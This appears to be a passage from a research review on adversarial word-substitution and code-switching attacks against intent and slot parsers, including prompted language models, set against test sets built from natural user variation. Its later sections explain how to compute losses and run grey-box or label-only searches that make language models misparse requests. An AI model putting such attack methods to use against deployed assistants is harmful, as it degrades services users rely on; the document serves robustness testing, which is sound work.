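Some of the damage on sentence pairs also has a cause that doesn't apply to single requests. Models for this task rely partly on words that appear in both sentences, and translating a word in one sentence removes the match. Tan and Joty tested this by putting the two sentences in different languages, without mixing languages within either sentence or using a search. The base model's accuracy fell from 74.1% to 66.1%.

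Their second task was closer to slot tagging, because the model had to mark the words in a passage that answered a question. They altered only the question, so the correct answer stayed in the same place as long as the question kept its meaning.

| Model | F1 before | F1 under attack | Exact answers before | Exact answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, large | 75.6 | 35.3 | 61.4% | 22.5% |
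| XLM-RoBERTa, base | 68.9 | 18.0 | 53.5% | 10.3% |
| m-BERT | 64.7 | 20.7 | 49.5% | 11.7% |

Here F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The large model's F1 fell by more than half, although the attack did not alter the passage. A similar weakness would explain how changing the carrier phrase can make a tagger mislabel a city name that the attacker left unchanged.

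When the attack mixed Hindi into English sentence pairs, writing the Hindi words in Latin letters instead of their own script lowered each of the four tested models' scores by 14 to 19 points. The attack on MultiATIS++ also inserted Chinese and Japanese words, but Birshert and Artemova don't report a test with transliterated words.

### Are words or phrases more damaging?

The two papers seem to disagree about which kind of attack is stronger. In Birshert and Artemova's experiment, the word-level attack reduced semantic accuracy to 14% and the phrase-level attack reduced it to 35%. Tan and Joty found their phrase-level attack stronger.

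The disagreement is largely about what the attacks were allowed to do. Tan and Joty normally filter the word-level candidates for wrong senses and apply the grammar rule to phrases. They also tried each attack without its restriction, on the same test in thirteen languages:

| Model | No attack | Words, filtered | Words, unfiltered | Phrases, with grammar rule | Phrases, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
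| XLM-RoBERTa, large | 81.10% | 28.28% | 6.06% | 11.31% | 5.22% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, base | 75.42% | 12.27% | 2.17% | 5.08% | 1.47% |
| m-BERT | 67.54% | 9.24% | 2.15% | 6.10% | 1.19% |

With the filter, replacing words does less damage than replacing phrases under the grammar rule, but without the filter, word replacement does more damage. Birshert and Artemova's word-level attack has no filter, so their ranking is unsurprising.

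However, their phrase-level attack has no grammar rule either, so the closest match to their comparison is between unfiltered words and phrases without the rule. In that comparison, phrases come out ahead by about a point for every model. All these scores are too close to zero to differ by much, so they can't explain why Birshert and Artemova found a gap of 21 points.

Mistranslation probably explains part of that gap, because only their word-level attack translates words without context. But wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain all of it. Suppose the labels were still correct for every phrase-level request and for every word-level request that the models got right. For accuracy on correctly labelled requests to be 35% under both attacks, the labels would have to be wrong for about 70% of the word-level requests that the models apparently got wrong. That is possible, given how badly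 some synonym attacks did when people checked them, but it would be a very high rate for a translator that mostly handles simple travel words. A mistranslation can also make a request harder without changing its labels. A bilingual reader can guess what "Buch a flight" means, for example, although nobody would say it.

The other likely cause is the difference in available replacements. A translator returns something for nearly every word, but an aligner can only supply words that someone used in the translated request. Translations of flight requests often leave city and airline names unchanged, so the phrase-level attack may have changed fewer slot values. This could have a large effect, because Dirkson and colleagues reduced taggers' performance much more by changing names than by changing the words around them. Counting the changed slot values under each attack would test this explanation.

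Tan and Joty provide a small piece of evidence on the effect of translation quality. They attacked the base XLM-RoBERTa model with French phrases, first from the dataset's reference translations and then from a translation system trained without any translated sentences. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 49.0% with the reference translations and to 46.8% with the machine translations. If the machine translations were worse, as they probably were, their errors lowered accuracy by only about two more points. Taking words from a whole sentence doesn't guarantee the right sense. In one of their Vietnamese examples, the "interest" paid on a loan became "sự quan tâm", which means interest in the sense of concern.

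A tester could separate the two causes with MultiATIS++, which contains a translation of every request. It would be easy to discard the word-level candidates that don't appear in the request's translation. Because this also leaves fewer candidates, the tester would need to compare the result with an attack that uses an equally small random sample of the unfiltered candidates. If the random sample did more damage, wrong translations would be the likely reason, although the filter may also reject correct translations in another grammatical form.

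The choice of encoder may also affect the ranking. m-BERT held up better than the base XLM-RoBERTa model with the grammar rule in place, but worse without it. Tan and Joty infer that m-BERT is more sensitive to broken word order within phrases. Birshert and Artemova report scores averaged over m-BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which could hide such a difference.

### Synonym attacks on intents and slots

There is much less evidence on same-language replacements. Le and colleagues tested TextFooler on SNIPS and MASSIVE, but only for intents, not slots. No published study appears to have run a full loss-guided synonym search against a joint model on ATIS, SNIPS or MASSIVE and measured the damage to both intent and slot predictions.

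In *NATURE*, the closest study, Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues (2021) altered requests from ATIS, SNIPS and NLU-ED, the last of which has about 25,000 requests and 69 intents. Each altered request has one change, which can be a synonym, a filler such as "like" or "if you can", or a similar-sounding word. The synonyms are BERT's predictions for a hidden word, restricted to the same part of speech.

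They built two test sets from these changes. For the random set, they chose the type of change at random and averaged the scores over ten rounds. For the hard set, they tried the different types on each request and kept the version where a BERT joint model gave the true class the lowest probability. This resembles a grey-box attack limited to one change. They then tested two other joint models, one built on BERT and one on an older recurrent network, so the hard set is also a transfer attack.

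Accuracy on the altered sets fell by up to 40%. That figure covers every type of change, so it doesn't measure the effect of synonyms alone. In the hard sets, synonyms made up about 75% of the changes for ATIS, 61% for NLU-ED and 30% for SNIPS, where more than half the changes added a filler to the end of the request.

Many of the substitutes are also not synonyms. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues list BERT's candidates for several words, including "sell" for "buy" and "slow" for "quickly". Both have the right part of speech, so the filter would let them through. In an example from SNIPS, "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist" becomes "play tune to sxsw fresh playlist". The user now seems to want to hear music rather than add it to a list, so a model that changes its intent prediction may well be right. Another version replaces "fresh" with "cool", which keeps the slot label but changes the name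 of the playlist. Keeping the version on which the model does worst makes these faulty substitutions more common, for the same reason as in any loss-guided search.

Other experiments on intents replace words without a search. *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (2021) tests a BERT joint model on ATIS and SNIPS with several kinds of everyday noise, including synonyms. *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding* (2020) masks and replaces three or four words per utterance in tests that include intent prediction. That is a large part of a short request, so the replacements could easily change the intent it expresses.

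Newer work has not filled the gap. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) tests intent classifiers on BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64, another collection of assistant requests. Its attack uses GPT-4o to replace keywords of the correct intent with keywords of a different one. This shows how strongly a classifier depends on certain words, but the new keywords are deliberately not synonyms, so the changed request may no longer express its original intent. Bouri and Saoud (2025) and Bouri and colleagues (2026) studied synonym substitution, but for classifying whole texts rather than for intents and slots.

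As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Birshert and Artemova's attacks on newer fine-tuned encoders, so it is unknown whether a more recent encoder trained on the same requests would also fall to 14%.

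## Test sets built from natural variation

An attack tests whether some wording of a request makes the model fail, but developers often need to know how frequently it fails on the wordings their users produce. To estimate this, a tester collects or imitates the variation in real requests and measures the model's average accuracy on it, without searching for the most damaging wording.

### Average case and worst case

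Suppose users phrase a request $x$ as $x'$ with probability $p(x' \mid x)$, and let $c(x')$ be 1 if the model parses that wording correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Over $N$ requests, the two accuracies from the discussion of lower bounds, $S$ with real speakers and $R$ in the worst case, are

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\,c(x'), \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\min_{x'} c(x').$$

For $S$, a wording counts in proportion to the number of people who use it. For $R$, a wording that almost nobody uses counts as much as the most common one. Here is an invented example with one request and two models:

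| Wording | Share of users | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| show flights to boston | 60% | right | right |
| find flights to boston | 25% | right | right |
| boston flights | 14% | right | wrong |
| exhibit flights to boston | 1% | wrong | right |

Model A is right for 99% of users and Model B for 86%. Model B would still rank first under a synonym attack, because the attack can replace "show" with "exhibit" but can't produce a query like "boston flights".

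Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, make the same argument for machine learning in general. Many robustness measures use the distance from an input to the nearest one that changes the prediction. They show that this distance does not validly measure how likely an accidental error is to change the prediction. They estimate that likelihood by drawing random errors from a model of how errors arise in the application. This method works only for inputs with few dimensions, so for requests in ordinary language, testers build test sets instead.

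Most of these test sets contain only altered requests, so their scores are not estimates of $S$. If a model correctly handles 86% of plain requests and 66% of altered ones, and one real request in ten contains such an alteration, its expected accuracy on real requests is 84%.

### Synonyms chosen by people

In *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, Sengupta, Krone and Mansour altered ATIS and SNIPS requests in seven ways common in messages to commercial assistants. Trained annotators made five kinds of change by hand, and programs added the misspellings and capital letters. The annotators left out any request they couldn't alter sensibly. The table gives a BERT joint model's scores, averaged over three training runs.

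| Change | Made by | ATIS requests | ATIS intent accuracy | ATIS slot F1 | SNIPS intent accuracy | SNIPS slot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average over the sets) | – | – | 97.9% | 94.5 | 98.3% | 97.0 |
| Synonyms | people | 225 | 76.8% | 91.0 | 98.5% | 96.3 |
| Paraphrases | people | 217 | 77.8% | 89.8 | 98.5% | 94.9 |
| Abbreviations | people | 99 | 85.5% | 78.0 | 97.6% | 88.1 |
| Other forms of a word | people | 115 | 97.4% | 94.7 | 98.0% | 96.5 |
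| Punctuation | people | 243 | 98.9% | 87.8 | – | – |
| Misspellings | program | 893 | 97.4% | 86.5 | 98.7% | 91.2 |
| All capitals | program | 893 | 72.2% | 22.7 | 23.3% | 5.0 |

Rewording ATIS requests with synonyms lowered intent accuracy by 19.8 points and slot F1 by only 2.8. In contrast, Birshert and Artemova's translation attacks hurt slot tagging far more than intent classification.

One likely reason is that the annotators changed only the carrier phrase, so every city, date and airline name stayed the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because the annotators followed the same rule for abbreviations, which lowered slot F1 by 16.5 points. In the paper's example, "to" becomes "2" in "from San Jose 2 NYC", which removes a word that marks the destination. "To" has no everyday synonym, so the annotators who wrote synonyms probably left most prepositions alone, but a translation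 attack can replace them.

The intent errors arise more simply, because the ATIS training data link "flight" to one intent and "plane" to another, for questions about aircraft. When an annotator wrote "planes" for "flights", the model predicted the aircraft intent. Sengupta and colleagues suggest that SNIPS did not have this problem because its carrier phrases are more varied, with 842 different words against 430 in ATIS. An attack on ATIS therefore partly measures how narrow its training data are.

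The human synonyms are also limited as evidence. With 225 requests, the margin of error on the 76.8% is about 5.5 points. Specialists checked a quarter of each set and found at least 95% of the examples realistic, but the paper doesn't describe a blind check of the labels, and some readers might think "show me planes to boston" is a request about aircraft.

Capital letters hurt the model's performance the most, and no word-replacement attack would have found this. The model uses a version of BERT that distinguishes upper and lower case and splits an unfamiliar word such as "WOULD" into pieces of one or two letters.

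### Paraphrases that changed the model's answer

Einolghozati and colleagues built their 2019 test sets from requests about weather and alarms. They translated each request into Czech or Spanish and back into English, keeping up to five versions. For example, "Restart alarm for school" became "reboot the alarm for school". They also generated variations by adding noise to the internal state of a network trained to reproduce requests. Their model's semantic accuracy was 87.1% on the original test set. On the new sets it ranged from 21.4% to 34.2% and averaged 29.2%.

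The 70% figure isn't the rate at which paraphrasing makes the model fail, because Einolghozati and colleagues saved annotation work by keeping only the versions for which the model predicted a different intent than it had for the original. Two annotators labelled these by hand, with a third settling disagreements, and they removed meaningless or ambiguous sentences. The model still got some of the rest right, because a change of intent can be correct. For example, "pause the alarm" is a plausible paraphrase of "cancel the alarm" but belongs to a different intent.

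The paper doesn't give the share of paraphrases that changed the prediction. If it was 5%, and the model did as well on the others as on ordinary requests, its accuracy on all the paraphrases would be about 84%. If it was 20%, accuracy would be about 76%. The test set combines the two approaches, since its candidates come from ordinary translation but are then selected for causing failures.

Even an ensemble of five similar models scored only 31.2% on the same sets, so most of the errors were not specific to a single training run.

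### Imitating speech

Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, introduced LAUG, a toolkit that alters requests in four ways:

- Word changes replace, insert, swap or delete words outside the slot values, or put in a new slot value and update its label.
- For a paraphrase, a language model writes a new request from the labels.
- For speech recognition errors, one program reads the request aloud and another transcribes it.
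- For disfluency, a program adds pauses, repetitions, false starts and corrections, using fillers and correction phrases as often as they occur in recorded phone calls.

People judged 1,000 altered requests of each kind from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about travel and local services. The F1 scores in the table cover intents and slots together.

| Change | Words changed | Slot values changed | Judged reasonable | Labels judged right | BERT's F1 |
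|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 93.40 |
| Word changes | 16.0% | 36.3% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 90.96 |
| Paraphrase | 74.4% | 13.3% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 88.51 |
| Speech recognition errors | 14.5% | 40.8% | 95.1% | 96.7% | 82.35 |
| Disfluency | 30.4% | 0.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 85.98 |

The ratings look much better than those for most synonym attacks, but the annotators answered easier questions. For speech recognition errors, they judged whether the new words sounded like the old ones, not whether they meant the same. Corrections such as "Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge" caused most of the damage from disfluency, and BERT scored 91.05 without them.

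Liu and colleagues then tested the models on real speech. They took 120 sets of labels from MultiWOZ and asked people to express each one aloud in two ways. The speakers recorded themselves on their own computers, with whatever background noise there was, and the toolkit's speech recogniser transcribed the 240 recordings. BERT scored 65.22, compared with an average of 86.95 on the four simulated sets.

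The simulations therefore reproduced less than a quarter of the drop that real speakers caused. Combining the four kinds of change might not close the gap, because their separate effects add up to 25.8 points, less than the real drop of 28.2, and only a quarter of BERT's errors on the recordings involved more than one problem. The most common problem, present in 44% of the errors, was wording unlike the training data.

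Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues (2023), in *Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness*, seem at first to contradict this, because their synthetic speech gave nearly the same results as real recordings. They converted MASSIVE requests to speech and transcribed the speech with Whisper, a more recent recogniser. The intent classifier's accuracy fell from 88% to 82–84%, depending on the synthetic voice, and the slot tagger's F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.61. They also compared synthetic voices with recordings of over a hundred speakers. Among requests that Whisper transcribed differently from the original text, 86% of the originally correct intent predictions remained correct with real voices, and 83% or 86% with synthetic ones.

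The difference probably arises because LAUG's speakers chose their own wording, while the recordings that Kubis and colleagues used matched written prompts, so only the voices varied. Synthetic speech may be a good substitute for real voices, but it doesn't show how people would phrase a request.

The amount of noise also matters. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, added noise to synthetic recordings of 120 requests before Whisper transcribed them. An intent classifier based on word counts scored 92.5% without noise, 93.3% with light noise and 80.0% at the noisiest level, where Whisper got 29% of the words wrong.

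The random and hard NATURE sets of Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of average and near-worst cases. A BERT-based model parsed 86.2% of the original ATIS requests correctly, 66.5% of the random set and 34.9% of the hard set. The random set uses each kind of change equally often, so it isn't a sample of real speech. Fourteen researchers judged about 94% of the slot labels in a sample of altered requests reasonable, but only 86% to 89% of the intents. In unaltered requests, they judged over 97% of the intents reasonable.

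Even a short filler can cause many parsing errors. A filler before the verb, such as "basically", left 85.6% of ATIS parses correct. A phrase such as "if you can" at the end of the request left 54.1% correct on ATIS and 13.1% on SNIPS.

### One request under several tests

Liu and colleagues print the request "I'm leaving from Leicester and should arrive in Cambridge by 13:45" altered in each of LAUG's four ways. The first four rows below use their versions. The last three are invented to show how other tests might change the same request.

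| Test | What changes | What an error would reveal | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAUG, word changes | "should" and "in" swap places, and the time becomes 06:54 | Reliance on exact word order or familiar times | Sentences people would really say |
| LAUG, paraphrase | "Departing from Leicester and going to Cambridge" | Reliance on wording seen in training | Speech and typing errors |
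| LAUG, speech recognition | "lester", "thirteen forty five" | Reliance on usual spellings and number formats | Whether the assistant can recover "Leicester" |
| LAUG, disfluency | "King's College sorry, i mean Cambridge" | Failure to discard a withdrawn value | New wording for the rest of the request |
| Human synonyms | "travelling from Leicester" | Reliance on the word "leaving" | Unfamiliar place names |
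| NATURE, end filler | "by 13:45 if you can" | Reliance on how requests usually end | Changes elsewhere in the sentence |
| Translation attack | "leaving de Leicester" | A damaging mixture of languages | How many users would say it |

BERT parsed the first three versions correctly but gave King's College as the destination in the fourth. For the third, the answer key lists the departure as "lester" because LAUG updates the label to match the transcript, so the parse counts as correct even if the assistant then finds no station of that name.

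### Do attack scores predict accuracy with real users?

No published study appears to have attacked a joint model and then measured the same model's accuracy with real users. The closest evidence on code-switching comes from Einolghozati, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *El Volumen Louder Por Favor*. They asked bilingual speakers to write requests about the weather or device settings in a mix of Spanish and English, and collected 5,800 of them in a dataset called CSTOP. The table shows how often a model built on XLM-RoBERTa parsed a mixed test request without any errors.

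| Training requests | Semantic accuracy on mixed requests |
|---|---|
| English only | 66.6% |
| Spanish only | 88.1% |
| English and Spanish | 91.2% |
| Mixed | 94.4% |

Under Birshert and Artemova's attacks, English-only models scored 5% to 10%, and models trained on seven languages scored 14% to 35%. Models scored much higher on CSTOP, which is consistent with the attack scores being a lower bound but doesn't establish it, because CSTOP parses also have fewer chances for error. CSTOP has only ten slot types, compared with 84 in MultiATIS++, and its requests contain few slot values.

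The speakers also mixed languages differently from the attack, which puts foreign words into an English sentence. The speakers mostly used Spanish for verbs and grammatical words and English for nouns and slot values, as in "Prende el privacy mode" ("turn on privacy mode"). This probably explains why training on Spanish alone worked so well for CSTOP. A tester could not have predicted that from the attack's results alone.

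In both experiments, models trained on several languages did better than models trained on English alone. But Birshert and Artemova's models already ranked that way on unaltered English requests, so the attack wasn't needed to predict the ranking.

Studies of other tasks disagree about whether attack scores track even ordinary test accuracy. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) reports a correlation of −0.28 between sentiment classifiers' accuracy and their robustness to three attacks, so more accurate models tended to be slightly easier to fool. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that more accurate image and text classifiers needed larger changes to make them fail.

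Data that Birshert and Artemova lacked now makes a direct test possible. *PRESTO* (Goel, Ammar and colleagues, 2023) provides about 553,000 requests by native speakers of six languages, including 75,501 that mix languages. A tester could train a model on the single-language requests, attack it with translations, and compare its accuracy under attack with its accuracy on the mixed-language requests. Because both kinds of request share the same labels, the comparison would show whether accuracy under attack really is lower, at least for people who write requests on instruction.

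### Choosing a test

To predict how an assistant will perform after release, a developer should test it on natural variation, weighted by how often each kind occurs. Logs of real requests are the best source of those weights. PRESTO can't supply them because its creators asked contributors for particular kinds of variation, such as code-switching. Its 14% share of mixed-language requests reflects those instructions rather than how often people switch languages.

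When logs aren't available, requests written by native speakers are the best substitute. Goel and colleagues warn that translated test sets often contain sentences no native speaker would say, and give an Arabic example from MASSIVE. But people can rewrite existing requests well. In *CST5* (2022), bilingual raters judged 99.2% of a sample of human-written Hindi–English requests to be natural and 97.7% to be equivalent to the English originals.

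Natural samples often miss rare failures. If one request in a thousand has a wording that breaks the parse, a random sample of 893 requests has a 41% chance of containing no such request. An attack that can produce the wording may find it within a few queries. Attacks are therefore more useful when a single error is costly, such as a payment to the wrong person, or when someone wants the model to fail, as with a content filter.

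The two methods also work well in sequence. A synonym attack on an ATIS model would probably show that "planes" causes errors on requests for flights. The tester can then ask people whether the intent label is still correct, and search the logs to see how many users say "planes" when they want a flight.

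## Attacking prompted language models that do the same tasks

A developer can now build an assistant without training a classifier or a tagger, by listing the intents and slots in a prompt and asking a general language model to fill them in. For "show departures from atlanta for american", the model might write "intent: flight; from: atlanta; airline: american". In some assistants, the model instead writes a function call, in which the function's name corresponds to the intent and its arguments to the slots. In both designs the model outputs text, and no output layer gives each intent or slot label a probability.

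Relabeling is easier for a prompted model than for a slot tagger because the answer key lists slot values instead of tagging each word. A tester who replaces "nonstop" with "sin escalas" changes the value in the key and has no BIO labels to repair. However, computing the loss and scoring the output are both harder.

### The loss of a written answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and on what it has written so far. If the developer's instructions are $q$, the user's request is $x$ and the correct answer consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the loss is

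$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid q, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum to train models that write function calls. An attacker with a local copy of the model can compute the sum in one pass by supplying the correct answer and reading the probability of each token.

The sum grows with the length of the answer, and dividing by the length causes a different problem. Here are three correct answers with invented probabilities:

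| Correct answer | Token probabilities | Sum | Average | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 | the correct answer |
| ground_service (3 tokens) | 0.30, 0.99, 0.99 | 1.22 | 0.41 | another intent, whose first token has 0.65 |
| an intent with two slots (8 tokens) | 0.90 each | 0.84 | 0.11 | the correct answer |

The sum makes the eight-token answer look less safe than "flight", although the model is surer of every token in it. Averaging instead makes "ground_service" look safer than "flight", although the model gets it wrong. The tokens after the first in a label are nearly certain, so averaging them in obscures the first token's low probability. The sum is better for attacking a single request because the correct answer stays the same across candidates, except when a replacement lengthens a slot value, which raises the sum as it does in a joint model.

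The loss can also rise without any error. If a replacement makes the model prefer "American Airlines" to the reference answer "american", the reference becomes less probable, but the assistant would probably search for the same flights. A tester therefore has to read the model's output before counting an attack as successful.

A tester can avoid most of this for the intent by giving each option a letter. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) attacked multiple-choice questions this way, converting the model's scores for A, B, C and D into four probabilities that guided the search. The paper calls the attack white-box, but it needs only output scores, so it counts as grey-box in this report. The 18 intents of MultiATIS++ could be labelled A to R. Slot values have no fixed list of options, so they still need the sum over tokens.

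### Models that return only text

All this requires log-probabilities, and some hosted models don't return them. An attacker is then left with label-only methods.

*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) offers a partial substitute, which is to ask the model how sure it is. The attack asks for several guesses, then for a confidence level for each, from "lowest" to "highest", and combines these into a rough probability. It tries synonyms from counter-fitted vectors for up to five randomly chosen words and keeps those that lower the stated confidence in the current answer. The paper compares the attack with SSPAttack, a label-only method, on Llama 3 8B, and reports query counts only for successful attacks.

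| Task | Label-only: success | Queries | Stated confidence: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 9.7% | 83 | 19.7% | 26 |
| News topics | 26.7% | 153 | 30.7% | 42 |
| Yes/no questions | 29.7% | 20 | 45.7% | 11 |

The confidence levels were least informative on the yes/no questions, yet the attack succeeded most often there. The model answered only 60% of those questions correctly before the attack, so many of its answers were probably close to guesses and easy to flip. Some of the successes are also doubtful. In one printed example, the attack changes "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women". Formento and colleagues treat the new version as still positive, but it has lost "refreshingly", the word that carried the praise.

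### Models that reason before they answer

When a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final answer $y$ depends on which reasoning $r$ it happened to produce:

$$p(y \mid q, x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid q, x)\, p(y \mid q, x, r).$$

An attacker cannot sum over every possible line of reasoning, so they have to estimate the probability of the correct answer by running the same request many times and counting how often that answer appears. If a replacement lowers the true probability from 0.90 to 0.80, 20 runs of each version give a margin of error of about 22 points on the 10-point difference. With 100 runs of each, the margin is still about 10 points. At 100 runs per version, a single greedy pass over a ten-word request would take 1,100 answers instead of 11. Attacking all 893 requests in the ATIS test set at that rate would take nearly a million.

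Noise also makes the search keep useless replacements, because a replacement with no effect will still appear to raise the loss about half the time. The tester should rerun the final request with fresh samples, since the search favors requests whose earlier samples happened to overstate the loss. With a local model, the tester can estimate the loss with less compute by sampling some reasoning, reading the probability of the correct answer after each sample, and averaging these probabilities. This wastes less information than counting right and wrong answers.

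### Format errors that look like slot errors

Unlike a tagger, which always returns one label per word, a language model can return an intent that isn't on the list, broken JSON (a standard text format for structured data) or nothing usable. A strict scoring program marks all of these as wrong.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) reports that one small reasoning model scored 0% on MASSIVE because its reasoning used up the 20-token limit before it reached an answer. The same model scored 85.8% on ATIS, where the prompt contained five worked examples. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini matched the required format only 71.37% of the time, which the paper attributes to excessive reasoning. The open model watt-tool-8B matched it 5.53% of the time, although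 its F1 score for tool selection was 88.30.

The tester's own software can also be at fault. According to *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages* (2026), a program that expects the wrong syntax for function calls will miss every call a model makes and give no warning.

On mixed-language requests, a prompted language model can make an error that a tagger can't, because it may translate the user's words instead of marking them. Chauhan and colleagues describe a Spanish food order that fails because the model picks the right function but fills in the arguments in English. They score each stage only if the previous one succeeded: whether the model called a function, whether it was the right one, whether the required arguments are there, and whether their values are in the user's language. A separate score covers the whole call. A tester attacking a prompted slot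 filler needs much the same breakdown, before and after the attack. Otherwise a replacement that only makes the JSON invalid will look the same as one that makes the model confuse two cities. The right language for the values also depends on the program that receives them.

### What researchers have measured on intents and slots

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a loss-guided search for word replacements, whether synonyms or translations, against a prompted model that predicts both intents and slots. Existing measurements use random noise or rewording.

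The largest covers intents only. Ganesh and colleagues prompted 41 open models of up to 9 billion parameters with 500 MASSIVE requests, then repeated the test with typos, with neighbouring words swapped, without punctuation and in lower case. Among the 28 models that had scored above 30%, swapping words cost 2.2 points on average and at most 6.4. Typos did more damage, and the amount varied widely:

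| Model | Points lost to typos |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25.9 |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best score on unaltered requests, 71.8%, so accuracy did not predict robustness well. These figures come from one random set of typos, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

Prompted models of this size also score much lower than fine-tuned ones even before an attack. On ATIS, 14 of the 40 comparable models scored below the 74.6% they would have got by answering "flight" every time. On MASSIVE, the most common mistake for 21 of the 41 models was to confuse a request to play music with a question about music. A fine-tuned classifier learns this distinction from thousands of examples, while a prompted model has only the names of the two intents. Attack results should therefore include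 only requests that the model originally got right, because otherwise errors caused by unclear labels will be attributed to the word replacements.

For slots, the best evidence is from 2023. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs*, gave ChatGPT 30 requests in each condition and compared it with PSSAT, a fine-tuned model built to withstand noise. These are slot F1 scores:

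| Requests | PSSAT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with an example for each slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.4 | 71.4 | 74.1 |
| Typos | 68.3 | 40.7 | 62.2 |
| Speech errors | 85.7 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Paraphrases | 91.5 | 55.6 | 75.6 |
| Shortened | 89.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Wordy | 85.8 | 55.6 | 71.8 |

Paraphrasing lowered ChatGPT's score by 16 points when the prompt had no examples, but did not lower it when examples were included. Thirty requests are too few to make any single cell reliable, and the last column shows the best result from six ways of choosing examples. Still, the prompt seems to have affected the scores about as much as the noise in the requests did. ChatGPT has changed so much since then that the scores are only of historical interest.

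### The user's words and the developer's instructions

A prompt combines the developer's instruction with the user's text, and only the user's text varies from request to request. Several studies of "prompt robustness" change the instruction instead. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, searched for the most damaging wording of an instruction, for example replacing "Evaluate the sentiment" with "Estimating the emotion". Replacing words with TextFooler's method reduced the accuracy of Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 by an average of 17.4%, and misspellings reduced it by 7.7%. These figures are useful to a developer choosing an instruction, but a user of a finished assistant could not cause these losses.

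*Brittlebench* (2026) reports that the effect of a change depends strongly on which part of the prompt it touches. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) attacks one component at a time, replacing 10% of its words with WordNet synonyms. A tester of an intent model should likewise keep the instructions fixed while attacking the request. The tester should be especially careful not to change the list of intents, because replacing "airfare" with a synonym there changes the answer the model is supposed to give.

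Two studies of other tasks suggest that rewording a whole sentence does less harm than replacing single words. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model marked students' answers. Synonym replacement hurt its reliability more than typos or scanning errors did, while paraphrases made almost no difference. *Brittlebench* also found paraphrases fairly harmless, and they sometimes improved the scores of open models. Bad synonyms are a likely reason for the difference. Some replacements in the grading study changed what the student had said, and the model was right to mark those answers down.

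Dubrovsky and colleagues found something similar with multiple-choice questions. They attacked Qwen2-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B one at a time and gave the altered questions to the other two models as well. BAE lowered accuracy more than misspellings did, but the target rarely lost over 5 points more than the others. The gap should have been wider if the search had found weaknesses specific to the target. Questions that had become harder, or had lost their correct answer, would lower accuracy on all three models. With only 285 questions, though, a gap of a few points would be hard to detect.

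### Words from another language

*Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 327 studies of code-switching and concluded that most language models still struggle with mixed-language input. However, the drops in performance are modest when nobody searches for the most damaging replacements.

In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put Arabic, German, French or Chinese words into English reading-comprehension, general-knowledge and sentence-pair questions. They replaced nouns in one version, following grammatical rules about where speakers switch languages, and about 20% of the words at random in the other. The table gives average accuracy for four of their eight models, with the range over the four languages.

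| Model | English | Nouns replaced | Random words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 47–50% | 43–51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 48–52% | 50–54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 66–67% | 67–68% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69% | 65–66% | 66% |

The researchers had expected random replacement to do more harm, but for the larger models it did slightly less. This doesn't prove that grammar is irrelevant, because the number of replaced words may differ between the versions.

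The direction of mixing mattered more. English words in an Arabic text raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35% to 48%. Adding English words to text in another language is the easier direction for a model that knows English best, and CSTOP's bilingual speakers mostly mixed their languages this way. An attack that puts Spanish words into English sentences may therefore overstate how hard such users' requests are.

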